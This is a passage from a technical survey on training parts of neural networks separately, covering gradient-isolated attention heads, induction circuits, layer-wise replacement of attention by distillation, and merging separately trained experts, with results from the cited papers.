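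But the heads were far from independent, because seven of the eight were trained together on the whole network's final loss. The eighth was switched off, not frozen, so the others learned to work without it instead of fitting what it left unexplained. As the paper points out, this is much like dropout, a standard method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Results also got worse as the groups shrank. Experts of six heads scored 28.1 BLEU, and preliminary tests with even fewer heads were disappointing. The experiment shows that heads can learn alongside a changing set of other heads, but it doesn't show that they can learn alone.

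Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, gave one head a target of its own. Semantic role labelling is the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. They trained one head to attend from each word to its syntactic parent, which for the subject of a sentence is usually the verb. If A[t, q] is the attention from word t to word q, the loss for that word is

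−log A[t, parent of t]

During training, the later layers received the correct parse in place of this head's attention weights. As a result, no gradient from the role-labelling loss reached the parameters that determine where the head attends, which learned only from syntax. The layers below the head still learned from all the losses.

With the head's own parses, the model scored 83.61 F1 on newspaper text, slightly below the 83.72 of a similar network without the syntactic head. (F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.) The syntactic head's advantage was that its parses could be replaced without retraining the model. When Strubell and colleagues used parses from a more accurate outside parser, the score rose to 84.99. On text from other genres, it rose from 71.91 to 74.66.

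The outside parser worked with layers it had never been trained with because annotators had decided in advance what a parse should look like. Denoising modules compose for the same reason. The approach requires each head to have a known, labelled function, and most heads in a language model don't have one.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) sets most of the attention patterns in a translation model's encoder by hand, so they need no training. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, has eight heads per layer. Seven of them have fixed patterns, such as attending to the previous token, the next token or the earlier part of the sentence. The value vectors and the rest of the network are trained normally. The table gives BLEU scores.

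| Encoder heads in each layer | English–German, 2.9 million sentences | Vietnamese–English, 133,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 25.02 | 26.15 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 24.63 | 29.16 |
| Eight fixed | 24.64 | 28.97 |
| One learned, no others | 23.87 | 25.03 |

With the larger dataset, fixing the patterns lowered the score by about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant for the model with one learned head. With the smaller dataset, it raised the score by about three points, presumably because there was too little data to learn the patterns reliably. The model did worse without the fixed heads.

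*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses an even simpler pattern, a bell curve centred on the current token or one of its neighbours. In one comparison, it reports 30.3 BLEU, against 30.0 for learned attention. It also finds that fixed heads in the same layer generally work best when they focus on different tokens, so the designer has to divide the work among the heads, which joint training would otherwise do.

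None of these experiments pretrained a large language model with gradient-isolated heads. The largest language model among them, from Peng and colleagues, had 249 million parameters, and all its heads learned from the final loss. This section's newer studies of heads use much smaller models and artificial tasks.

### Learning where to attend and what to do with the result

Fixed patterns work when the designer knows which positions matter. If that depends on the task, the attention weights and the output weights have to suit each other, and training only one of them can fail even in a model with a single head. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves this for a very simple task, in which the model decides whether a string of any length contains one particular symbol, s. The alphabet has d symbols, and the model has to learn from examples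 which one is s.

The model has one attention head and a linear output:

output = β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ + … + β_dγ_d − 1

Here γᵢ is the total share of attention on copies of symbol i, and βᵢ is that symbol's output weight. The shares add up to 1. A good solution puts nearly all the attention on s whenever it appears, sets the output weight of s to 2 and sets the others to 0. The output is then close to +1 if the string contains s, and −1 if it does not.

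Two special cases show why neither half can learn the task alone:

- Suppose attention stays uniform and only the output weights learn. A single s in a string of five symbols gets a fifth of the attention, so its weight would have to be 10 for the output to reach +1. In a string of 50 symbols, the weight would have to be 100. No single weight suits both strings.
- Suppose the output weights are all equal to some β and only the attention learns. The output is then β − 1 for every string, wherever the head attends. Changing the attention makes no difference, so the gradient is zero.

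The proofs show that if either half is fixed without regard to the target symbol s, then for some s even the best setting of the other half leaves a substantial error. Updating uniform attention once and then fully training the output also fails.

Reversing the order solves the problem. One update to the output weights makes the weight on s slightly larger than the rest, which gives the attention a useful gradient. One large update then moves the attention to s, and further training of the output weights finishes the job. Han and Ghoshdastidar tested these schedules with 50 symbols:

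| Training schedule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 50% |
| Output only | 86% |
| One attention update, then output | 76% |
| One output update, one attention update, then output | 100% |
| Both together | 100% |

The schedule that starts with the output also matched joint training on four of five other tasks. On the fifth, deciding whether a string contains both of two given symbols, it reached 93%, compared with 99% for joint training and 94% for training the attention alone. The model with only its attention trained had four heads with random output weights. Some of these heads may have favoured one of the target symbols from the start, which would give their attention a useful gradient.

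The proofs therefore rule out training one half while the other stays at an uninformed setting, but they do not rule out updating the halves separately. Alternating between them works, as it does with a + b. Each update still uses the final loss, computed with the other half in its current state.

The result is also weaker with more heads, because training the output alone is enough when there are d heads, each set by hand to look for a different symbol. A further proof shows that a small multiple of √d heads is too few, at least when the output weights cannot grow very large. Fixed heads may have worked well in translation because a few neighbouring positions cover most of what an encoder needs.

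### Heads that need a partner in another layer

Some heads are useful only in combination with a head in another layer. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie" again. The model can predict "Curie" in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about "Marie" to the position of "Curie".
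2. At the second "Marie", the induction head looks for a position that carries this information and finds "Curie".
3. The induction head copies "Curie" to the output.

Without the previous-token head, the induction head has nothing to match. Without the induction head, nothing uses the copied information.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how this circuit forms in two-layer transformers with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward sublayers. Each training sequence showed two images with labels, then repeated one of the images, and the model had to output that image's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. The model first reached 50% accuracy by guessing between the two labels it had just seen. It stayed there for a long time, then improved abruptly to nearly 100% as induction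 heads formed.

To find out what caused the delay, they clamped parts of the circuit. This means holding some of the network's internal values at their ideal settings from the start of training while the rest of the circuit learns from the final loss.

| Part clamped | Part left to learn | Course of learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole circuit | Long plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
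| Attention pattern of one previous-token head | Everything else | Similar |
| Everything the previous-token head does | Matching and copying in layer 2 | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

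Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the abrupt jump: the previous-token head, the matching and the copying. Each learns fairly smoothly once the other two work. They illustrate this with a toy model whose output is a product of three learned quantities. In its simplest form, the output is abc, the target is 1, and the gradient of the squared error (halved for convenience) with respect to a is

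−(1 − abc) · bc

If all three start at 0.1, the gradient has a size of about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Heads that multiply therefore get almost no gradient until the other heads work, unlike heads that add, which overshoot when trained separately.

With clamping, the part being trained still receives the final loss, and the parts it interacts with behave perfectly, so clamping is not local training. The experiments show that each subcircuit is easy to learn under these conditions, but they do not identify a local objective that would produce it without the final loss or perfect behavior from the other parts.

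Within a layer, the heads were much more replaceable. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one of the eight heads in layer 2 active, it learned the task whichever head they chose, though somewhat more slowly than with all eight. Ordinary training also produced three previous-token heads, which fed the induction heads in an overlapping pattern rather than in fixed pairs. A method that trained heads separately would not need to reproduce specific pairs, but it would need to produce at least one suitable head in the earlier layer.

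### Would a local loss produce the earlier head?

Singh and colleagues presume that neither a previous-token head nor an induction head reduces the loss by itself, but they do not test a local loss. The following is therefore an inference from how the circuit works.

On their task, a local loss would probably not produce the previous-token head. Suppose layer 1 is gradient-isolated and has a linear local predictor trained to output the label at the repeated image. This loss depends only on what layer 1 writes at that position. Layer 2 needs information at an earlier position, next to the correct label, and the local loss does not reward layer 1 for putting it there. At the repeated image, the previous token is one of the two candidate labels, and copying it is no better than guessing.

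Ordinary text is more favourable, because the model predicts a token at every position and the previous token often helps. For example, different words are likely to follow "made of" and "in front of". A local next-token loss would therefore reward a head that attends to the previous token. But with a linear predictor, the head only has to write which next words "made" makes more likely. The induction head needs the identity of the previous token, "made", in a form that it can match later. These two kinds of information overlap, but it is unclear whether they overlap enough.

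A larger local predictor should help. If it contains a transformer layer, that layer could form its own induction head, and the local loss would then train layer 1 to supply that head's input. A block of two or more layers can also hold the whole circuit. The blocks in Moon and colleagues' language models were at least three layers deep, so their small loss gaps do not show that single layers or heads could learn such circuits separately. Wu and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained each layer alone, possibly in part because such circuits were missing.

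An engineer could also fix the previous-token head's attention pattern by hand, as Raganato and colleagues did in translation. Of their seven fixed patterns, attention to the previous word mattered most in the full-size English–German model, where disabling it lowered the score by about three points. The clamping results suggest that fixing the attention pattern alone would not make an induction circuit form faster. Learning sped up only when the clamped head also wrote its information into the residual stream in a form clearly separate from everything else there.

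Longer chains of heads may need help to train even when gradients can reach every layer. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained transformers on an abstract version of puzzles such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?" Each input mixed four such chains. Sixty-four models with one to eight layers had only the final answers as targets, and all failed on chains of three steps. Their error stayed above 0.7, while a model that averaged the four possible answers would have an error of 0.75.

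Another 64 models also had to output every intermediate answer. These learned the five-step chains one step at a time, and the later steps needed deeper models. In a 24-layer model with one head per layer, an induction head formed first, after about 450 passes through the data. Heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 then appeared in order, each building on the earlier ones.

The intermediate targets in Muşat's experiments were part of the final loss, and gradients flowed through the whole network, so this was not local training either. But the result suggests that a chain of dependent heads forms more easily when each step is rewarded separately. Local losses at successive layers could provide these rewards if their targets matched the steps. The intermediate answers are known in the puzzles but not labelled in ordinary text, and a next-token loss at every layer trains each layer to predict the final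 answer instead.

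## Modules trained inside a frozen stand-in for the rest of the network

Singh and colleagues found that each part of an induction circuit is easy to learn once the other parts work. Training with a stand-in model applies the same idea to groups of layers. A frozen network supplies working versions of the other layers while each module trains. But each module then learns to work with the frozen network, and after assembly it has to work with the other new modules.

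### Compatibility without communication

Two modules are compatible if the upper one can use the lower one's output without further training. There is no reason to expect modules that start from different random weights to be compatible, even if both learn useful features. For example, the lower module might represent fur in an image along one direction in its output space, while the upper module detects it along another.

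Ni and colleagues describe a dilemma between independence and compatibility. Modules trained in complete isolation may not fit together. Exchanging activations or gradients lets them adapt to each other, but they then have to wait for each other and are no longer independent. Gradient isolation stops the exchange of gradients but not of activations.

A stand-in model avoids the exchange by giving all modules the same fixed reference. Suppose the stand-in has four modules, S₁ to S₄, and the task is to train M₂, the second module of a larger network. Let s₁ be the output of S₁ for a given image. One option is imitation, which trains M₂ to reproduce the output of S₂:

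ℒ = distance between M₂(s₁) and S₂(s₁)

The other is cooperation, which Ni and colleagues call module incubation. M₂ takes the place of S₂ and trains on the task itself, with y as the correct label:

ℒ = cross-entropy(S₄(S₃(M₂(s₁))), y)

Imitation fully specifies the module's output, but M₂ can then do no better than S₂. This wastes most of M₂'s capacity if M₂ has many layers and S₂ has only one. Under cooperation, M₂ can produce any output that S₃ and S₄ turn into a better answer.

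The frozen S₃ keeps M₂'s output in roughly the format that S₂ used, and M₃ learns to process that format because it trains on S₂'s output. M₂ and M₃ are therefore likely to be compatible. This isn't guaranteed, because M₂ can change any part of its output that doesn't affect S₃, and M₃ may have come to depend on that part.

### Deep Incubation

In Deep Incubation, the stand-in is a four-layer vision transformer, which Ni and colleagues first train end to end for 300 epochs. They then train each quarter of the large transformer in place of one of these layers, assemble the quarters, and fine-tune them together.

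Ni and colleagues compared the resulting models with two end-to-end baselines on ImageNet. They trained the first baseline themselves with standard settings, which they adjusted for the two larger models because training was unstable otherwise. The second baseline comes from earlier work that searched systematically for better settings.

| Model | Parameters | Deep Incubation | Their end-to-end baseline | Better-tuned end-to-end baseline |
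|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 87M | 82.4% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| ViT-Large | 304M | 83.9% | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| ViT-Huge | 632M | 84.3% | 81.6% | 83.1% |

The better baseline cuts the gain for ViT-Huge from 2.7 points to 1.2 and nearly eliminates the gain for ViT-Base. Deep Incubation's settings were not tuned similarly, so its scores might also improve if they were.

Part of the gain comes from less overfitting. When Ni and colleagues trained ViT-Base on a quarter of the ImageNet images, Deep Incubation reached 72.9% accuracy and end-to-end training reached 65.7%, even though end-to-end training had the lower training loss. This advantage may not carry over to language models, which normally see most of their training text only once, so they have less opportunity to overfit.

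The shallowest stand-in, with one layer per module, worked best. Ni and colleagues suggest that the training signal reaches a module more easily through fewer frozen layers. Imitation did worse than cooperation, especially when the stand-in was small.

### How well the modules fit before fine-tuning

Ni and colleagues plot the accuracy of ViT-Huge from the moment its modules are assembled. The curve starts above the one for end-to-end training, but they do not state the starting accuracy. The closest figure they give is for a 128-layer transformer on CIFAR-100, which reached 71.2% after one epoch of joint fine-tuning. End-to-end training reached 69.4%, Deep Incubation's full schedule reached 77.2%, and the stand-in alone reached 64.9%.

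One epoch is far too short to train 128 layers from scratch, so the modules must already have fitted together fairly well. But one epoch may be long enough to repair simple mismatches, such as outputs that are too large or too small. The end-to-end baseline is also weak because training works less well at this depth. A 32-layer model trained end to end reached 72.8%, slightly better than the assembled 128-layer model after its one epoch.

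### Puzzle: copying the layers of a large model

Imitation is limiting when the stand-in is weak, but much more useful when it is strong. A strong stand-in requires a good model that already exists, so this does little to help train a new model, but it helps engineers who want a version of the existing one that needs less compute.

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) used imitation to speed up Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For each of the model's 80 layers, it considered six versions of the attention sublayer and nine of the feed-forward sublayer, including the original, smaller copies, a single linear map and no sublayer at all. These 54 combinations per layer give about 10¹³⁸ possible networks, too many to train each one, so *Puzzle* trained the replacement sublayers separately and then searched for a good combination.

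Every replacement receives activations from the original model. If oₚ is the original layer's output and o_c is the output with the replacement in place, the local loss is

ℒ = MSE(oₚ, o_c) / MSE(oₚ, 0)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A loss of 0 means a perfect copy, and a loss of 1 is no better than outputting zeros. While a new attention sublayer trains, the layer keeps its original feed-forward sublayer, and vice versa. Two replacements for the same layer therefore meet for the first time in the assembled model.

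To choose among them, Bercovich and colleagues put each replacement into the original model by itself and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Among the combinations that met their speed and memory targets, an optimiser then looked for the one with the smallest total change. Adding up the changes assumes that replacements do not make each other's errors worse.

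The main result was Nemotron-51B, which runs about twice as fast as the original. Another was a faster version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table includes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10.

| Model and test | Original | After assembly | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Llama 70B, MMLU | 81.66% | 78.39% | 80.20% |
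| From Llama 70B, MT-Bench | 8.93 | 8.67 | 8.99 |
| From Llama 8B, MMLU | 69.40% | 65.25% | 65.46% |
| From Llama 8B, MT-Bench | 8.34 | 7.29 | 8.25 |

The larger model's MMLU score fell 3.3 points after assembly, and joint training on 45 billion tokens recovered just over half of that. The smaller model recovered most of its conversational ability but almost none of the points it lost on MMLU.

The high scores after assembly are weaker evidence for composition than they appear. Nemotron-51B keeps the full computation of layers 16 to 42, so about a third of the network provides little test of composition. Trained models also perform surprisingly well with sublayers missing. When Bercovich and colleagues deleted sublayers without training replacements, the model still scored 75.40% on MMLU at about the same speed. The wider choice of replacements, with local training, therefore added about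 three MMLU points.

The choice of combination mattered more. A simpler, greedy search through the same set of replacements gave 70.74% before joint training. After 10 billion tokens of joint training, a random combination scored 66.02% and Nemotron-51B scored 79.7%. The replacements work well together when the combination is chosen carefully, but they can't be swapped freely.

### Replacing attention layer by layer

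Attention is a popular target for replacement because its cost grows quickly with the length of the text. Each new token has to be compared with every earlier one, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Ordinary attention, called softmax attention, weights a value vector vᵢ in proportion to exp(q · kᵢ/√d), where q is the query, kᵢ is the key and d is their width. Linear attention replaces this exponential with a product of two learned feature vectors, φ(q) · φ(kᵢ). The head's output becomes

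φ(q)ᵀ [Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ] / φ(q)ᵀ [Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)]

Neither sum depends on the query, so the model can store both as running totals and update them with each new token. Memory use no longer grows with the length of the text. State-space models such as Mamba also compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. However, a fixed-size state cannot keep every detail of a long text.

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, replaced the attention in Phi-1.5, a language model with 24 layers and 1.3 billion parameters, with a form of Mamba. Their method, MOHAWK, has three stages. The first compares two matrices for each layer, where A contains the attention weights between positions and B is the corresponding matrix for the Mamba layer:

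ℒ₁ = ‖A(u) − B(u)‖

The input u comes from the original model's preceding layer. The second stage uses the same kind of input and compares the full outputs:

ℒ₂ = ‖attention output(u) − Mamba output(u)‖

All layers can go through these two stages in parallel. The third stage copies the remaining weights from the original model and trains the whole network to match that model's predictions.

To see what each stage contributed, Bick and colleagues also trained models with only some of the stages. As a control, they replaced the attention sublayers with randomly initialized ones of the same design. The table gives average accuracy on six language tests, with accuracy on LAMBADA in brackets. The original model scored 64.9% (53.4%).

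| Replacement | Stage 2 only | All three stages |
|---|---|---|
| New attention in every layer | 63.1% (51.3%) | 64.9% (54.2%) |
| Mamba in 20 of 24 layers | 58.1% (36.1%) | 64.0% (52.0%) |
| Mamba in every layer | 53.3% (18.9%) | 62.7% (49.2%) |

The first row is especially good evidence for composition, because the assembled model scored within two points of the original even though its new attention sublayers trained only to match their own targets. Separate training therefore did little damage when the replacements could do everything the originals did. Much of the larger drop with Mamba probably occurs because Mamba can't reproduce attention exactly. The drop also varied by task. With Mamba in every layer and only stage 2 training, accuracy on the easier ARC science test fell only from 75.6% to 75.4%, while accuracy on LAMBADA fell by almost two-thirds.

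Local training also prepared the model well for joint training. The all-Mamba model averaged 54.5% when trained with stage 3 alone and 62.7% when the same total number of tokens was divided among all three stages.

### Large errors that joint training quickly repairs

Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, replaced softmax attention with linear attention in two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained only the feature maps φ, using the mean squared error between the outputs of the two kinds of attention:

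ℒ = average of (y − ŷ)²

Here y is the softmax output and ŷ is the linear one. During this stage, each layer passes y to the next, so no layer receives the approximation ŷ as input. After the swap, Zhang and colleagues trained small corrections to the attention weights using the ordinary next-token loss. They used LoRA, which restricts each correction to a product of two narrow matrices and so adds few parameters.

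The swapped models performed poorly before this joint step, with perplexity on held-out instruction data between 19 and 79, depending on the model and the type of feature map. Joint training lowered it to between 3.0 and 4.1, an improvement of 1.8 to 3.0 nats per token. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the style of the instruction data, since only the joint step trained the model to predict that text. Without the local stage, perplexity after the swap was between 561 and 2,497, so the local stage had already removed most of the initial damage.

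Later versions of LoLCATs also kept softmax attention for the 64 most recent tokens. The next table shows MMLU scores for Llama 3.1 models with this design, all after joint training.

| Model | Original | No local training | Local training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 66.1% | 51.4% | 54.9% |
| 70B | 78.8% | 28.7% | 67.7% |
| 405B | 83.0% | 33.9% | 72.2% |

Without local training, the two larger models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and they still lost about 11 points with it. The converted 405B model matched or slightly exceeded the original on five other tests, so an average over easier tests can hide a substantial loss.

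Zhang and colleagues also found that when all layers trained together, later layers could have up to 200 times the error of earlier ones. Training all 126 layers of the 405B model at once failed to produce a usable model, so they trained smaller groups of layers separately. Shared settings, such as one learning rate for every layer, are a more likely cause than interference through gradients, which is unlikely because each layer already received clean inputs and had its own loss.

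Later replacements for attention have reduced the drop in MMLU scores. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) replaced all softmax attention in models of up to 72 billion parameters with recurrent layers. The local loss is the distance between the outputs of the new and original attention sublayers. Training on this loss takes 100 million tokens, and joint training to match the original model's predictions takes another 250 to 700 million.

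To compare conversions of different models, they use a relative score:

(student − chance) / (original − chance)

A converted model scores 100% if it matches the original and 0% if it only guesses. After joint training, Goldstein and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.4% on MMLU and 98.2% on LAMBADA. Bick and colleagues' all-Mamba model scored 93.8% on LAMBADA but −4.7% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing. Goldstein and colleagues found that a recurrent design that matched attention more closely in the local stage also did better in joint training. Their models still had trouble with complex tasks over long texts.

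### Small errors in a long chain

In most of these methods, a module trains on clean inputs from the original network but receives imperfect ones after assembly. Bercovich and colleagues point out that later modules were not trained on the errors of earlier ones, so the errors can compound.

Suppose that each module adds an error equal to 1% of the signal and multiplies any error in its input by a factor g. The error after module k is then

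eₖ = g · eₖ₋₁ + 1%

With no error at the start, this gives:

| Factor g | After 4 modules | After 32 modules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 9.7% |
| 1.0 | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| 1.05 | 4.3% | 75.3% |

If each module slightly amplifies errors, the effect is small over four modules but large over 32. In a transformer, the residual stream carries an error upwards unchanged unless it changes what a later layer adds, so g = 1 is a natural reference point.

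The example assumes that all errors point in the same direction and so add up fully. Errors in unrelated directions would partly cancel, so with g = 1 the error after 32 modules would be only √32 × 1%, or about 5.7%. Real modules could also do worse than those in the example, because unfamiliar inputs may increase the error each module adds.

Leaving some layers unchanged reduces the number of new errors. In Bick and colleagues' experiment, keeping four attention layers reduced the drop after stage 2 from 11.6 to 6.8 points. This is consistent with errors accumulating, but those four layers may also do work that Mamba cannot.

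Recent methods differ in how they decide which attention layers to keep. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) trains a recurrent replacement for each attention layer independently, again using mean squared error. It then tests each replacement alone in the original model and keeps attention in the quarter of layers where this test suggests it matters most, mainly for recalling earlier text. This test does not measure how errors accumulate across replacements, because all the other layers are still the originals. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) instead starts with linear attention in every layer, restores softmax attention in one layer at a time, and measures how much closer the model's predictions get to the original's after brief training. This tests each layer alongside other imperfect replacements, as in the final model.

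Much of the newer work still needs joint training, even with better local training. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reuses all three stages of MOHAWK. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) first matches attention outputs layer by layer, then trains every parameter end to end. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) converts softmax attention in two smaller steps, first to linear attention and then to Mamba, but also finishes by fine-tuning the whole model. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) trains linear replacements in parallel and uses a greedy search to decide which layers to swap.

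Engineers could also train the modules in order, giving each one the actual output of the finished modules below it so that it could learn to correct their errors. But they couldn't start training a module until the previous one was finished, which brings back the choice between independence and compatibility.

### Where the interfaces come from

In Puzzle and the attention replacements, end-to-end training had already determined what each layer passes to the next. The new modules only had to reproduce it, and most of the surrounding weights stayed in place. LoPT also relies on an existing interface, as do replacements built to make a trained model easier to interpret. Bick and colleagues' control experiment suggests that a module may need little or no training alongside the other new modules if it can closely match the part it replaces.

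Deep Incubation is a more demanding test because the modules learn new features and the stand-in is small. A four-layer network with an accuracy of 64.9% was enough to coordinate the training of a 128-layer one. But the small network had itself been trained end to end. Skipping this pre-training lowered the final accuracy more than letting the stand-in change while the modules trained did.

Modules can therefore learn a working interface from another network, even a small and fairly weak one. This does not show that separately trained modules can develop compatible interfaces without such a network, which would be a stronger result. Experts trained on separate data usually share a reference too, because they start as copies of the same model.

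## Experts and slices of a network trained in parallel

Like the heads in a layer, some larger modules sit side by side, and the layers above receive only the sum of their outputs.

Experts and slices are two kinds of parallel module that researchers have trained separately. An expert is a feed-forward sublayer trained on its own data, such as mathematics or news, and a router later selects which experts process each token. A slice is a subset of one network's heads and neurons, which one machine trains and writes back into the shared weights. Researchers usually train experts for a long time and join them once, but they merge slices every few steps. Both kinds of module learn from a next-token loss at the end of a full-depth network, so neither needs a local loss.

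### Experts that train apart and then together

The method of *Branch-Train-MiX*, which a team at Meta published in 2024, has four steps:

1. Make three copies of Llama-2 7B, a general language model.
2. Continue training every parameter of each copy on one subject. The copies get 201 billion tokens of mathematics, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia.
3. In each layer, place the feed-forward sublayers of the three copies and the original model side by side as four experts. Average all the other weights, including attention.
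4. Add a router to each layer and train the whole model on another 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

For a token with vector x, the router scores every expert, keeps the two highest-scoring and gives them weights gᵢ that add up to 1. The layer's feed-forward output is the sum of gᵢ(x) · FFᵢ(x) over those two.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.7 |
| Separate copies, outputs averaged, no joint training | 43.4 |
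| One ordinary model trained on all the data | 44.5 |
| Four identical experts trained jointly, same data | 46.3 |
| Four identical experts trained jointly, similar computation | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 47.9 |

Separate training did slightly better than joint training on a similar budget, partly because the copies ran faster and processed more than twice as many tokens. But the final score was taken after the copies had also been trained jointly, so it does not measure composition.

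In a shorter but more informative experiment, with 10 billion tokens of joint training, the average on five tests was 34.7 when the team froze the experts during this stage and 34.6 when the experts could change. The feed-forward sublayers therefore did not need to adapt to each other, as the router and the averaged attention weights adapted instead.

The neurons within an expert were much less independent. The team cut each expert into quarters and built four new experts, each with one quarter from every original. Only two of the four were active for each token, so each token used only half of each original expert's neurons. The average fell to 22.2, even after the same joint training.

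### Joining experts without joint training

The last step of Branch-Train-MiX requires one party to have access to all the data. *FlexOlmo* is designed for data owners who cannot share theirs, so it has to make the experts compatible beforehand.

Each owner takes the public model and puts two copies of the feed-forward sublayer side by side in every layer. The owner trains one copy on their own data and freezes the other, along with the attention and all other inherited weights. The trained expert learns to work alongside the frozen public expert, which remains in the assembled model.

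The router also comes in separate pieces. Each expert has a vector rᵢ, and its score for a token is rᵢ · x. This vector starts as the average embedding of documents from the owner's data, which a separate embedding model supplies. It then trains along with the expert, competing only against a frozen vector r_pub for the public expert. Assembly simply collects the vectors:

scores = (r_pub · x, r₁ · x + b₁, …, rₙ · x + bₙ)

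The experts' vectors were never trained against each other, so the team adds a negative bias bᵢ to each expert's score. An expert is then chosen over the public one only if its score before the bias is higher by a clear margin. The model can be used at this point, although the team also tried tuning the router on 5 billion tokens of public text resembling the owners' data.

In the main comparison, the public model is joined with experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The joint models in the last two rows are also mixtures of experts, but they are trained on all the data together.

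| Model | Average score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| Plain average of the weights | 39.6 | 17.5 |
| Average weighted to suit each input | 42.2 | 18.5 |
| Average of the models' output probabilities | 43.4 | 21.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 |
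| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 |

This directly tests composition, and the experts combine fairly well. With router tuning, FlexOlmo improves on the public model by about three-quarters as much as joint training on the same data does.

Plain averaging does badly on mathematics because it dilutes what each expert learned. If all models start from the weights θ₀, the average of four is

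θ₀ + ¼ · [(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + (θ₃ − θ₀) + (θ₄ − θ₀)]

so only a quarter of each expert's change survives.

Averaging the models' output probabilities is a more useful baseline, because the models never have to work together internally. Without router tuning, FlexOlmo beats this ensemble only because of mathematics. On the other seven groups of tests, FlexOlmo averages 46.1 and the ensemble 46.5. The ensemble seems to score low on mathematics because it doesn't rely on the right expert, which scores 50.4 by itself. With seven experts besides the public one, FlexOlmo leads by 1.2 points when mathematics is excluded. Mixing experts inside the network therefore works, but most of its measured advantage comes from better routing on one subject.

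### The starting point, the frozen parts and the router

All the experts above start from the same model, so we cannot tell from these comparisons how much the shared start contributes. It clearly matters for averaging. Suppose two networks each have one neuron that detects feature a and another that detects b, but in opposite order. They compute the same function, yet averaging their weights produces two identical neurons that respond to a mixture of a and b. Copies of one model start with their neurons in the same order. Experts placed side by side do not have this problem, but they still need to read and write the residual stream in a common basis, which a shared starting model provides.

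The benefit of a shared start fades as the copies train. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares image models fine-tuned for 256 and 2,048 steps. The longer training raised the experts' average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0% but lowered the merged model's accuracy by about 3 points with the simpler merging methods. In language models, the experts improved by 3.7 points over the same interval, while every merged model got worse by at least 2.4 points.

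Experts can also start from a model closer to the final task. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, trains all its experts from one model that can already follow instructions. This worked much better than taking the embeddings of special tokens, during merging, from the experts that had trained them. Each expert's training also included a little data from other subjects, because otherwise some experts made others worse after merging. Even small differences in formatting could cause this.

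FlexOlmo's ablations give better evidence about the frozen parts. Without the training that teaches experts to coordinate with the frozen public model, the average score drops to 38.8 and the mathematics score to 19.3. The experts in this variant still share a starting point, so a shared starting point alone is not enough to make them work well together. The average is 7.9 points below the full method's. It is unclear whether this variant also lacks the bias and the initial document embeddings; if it does, the loss from removing the coordination training is 5.6 points. Either way, this is the largest effect among the ablations. But the variant removes both the frozen attention and the frozen public expert, so the experiment does not show which of them matters more.

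The details of the router have smaller effects. Removing the bias lowers the score by 0.9 points, and also removing the document embeddings lowers it by another 1.4. With random starting vectors, the experts' router vectors ended up very similar, which made choosing between experts harder. Router tuning adds 1.1 points. These tests used only 100 questions per subtask, so differences of about a point are uncertain. None of the ablations removes the router entirely, but the ensemble's poor mathematics score suggests that choosing the right expert matters a great deal.

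Several newer methods prepare parts for merging while they train. *SMAT* (2026) periodically scales, masks and perturbs an expert's parameters during training to imitate the effects of merging. It reports better merged models for less than 2% more training time. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) trains every branch on a mixture of objectives. Merging an expert in short answers with an expert in long reasoning produced a model with only one of the two behaviours, while merging branches trained on mixtures preserved both. Training on mixtures makes merging easier but leaves the branches less independent. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends modular training with experts to post-training.

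Another option is to leave the experts intact and train new connections between them. *MixtureKit* (2025), a software framework for combining experts, describes a method called Branch-Train-Stitch that trains mainly small connecting layers. Adding new experts takes little compute, but the connecting layers still have to be trained to use them.

### Topics and tokens

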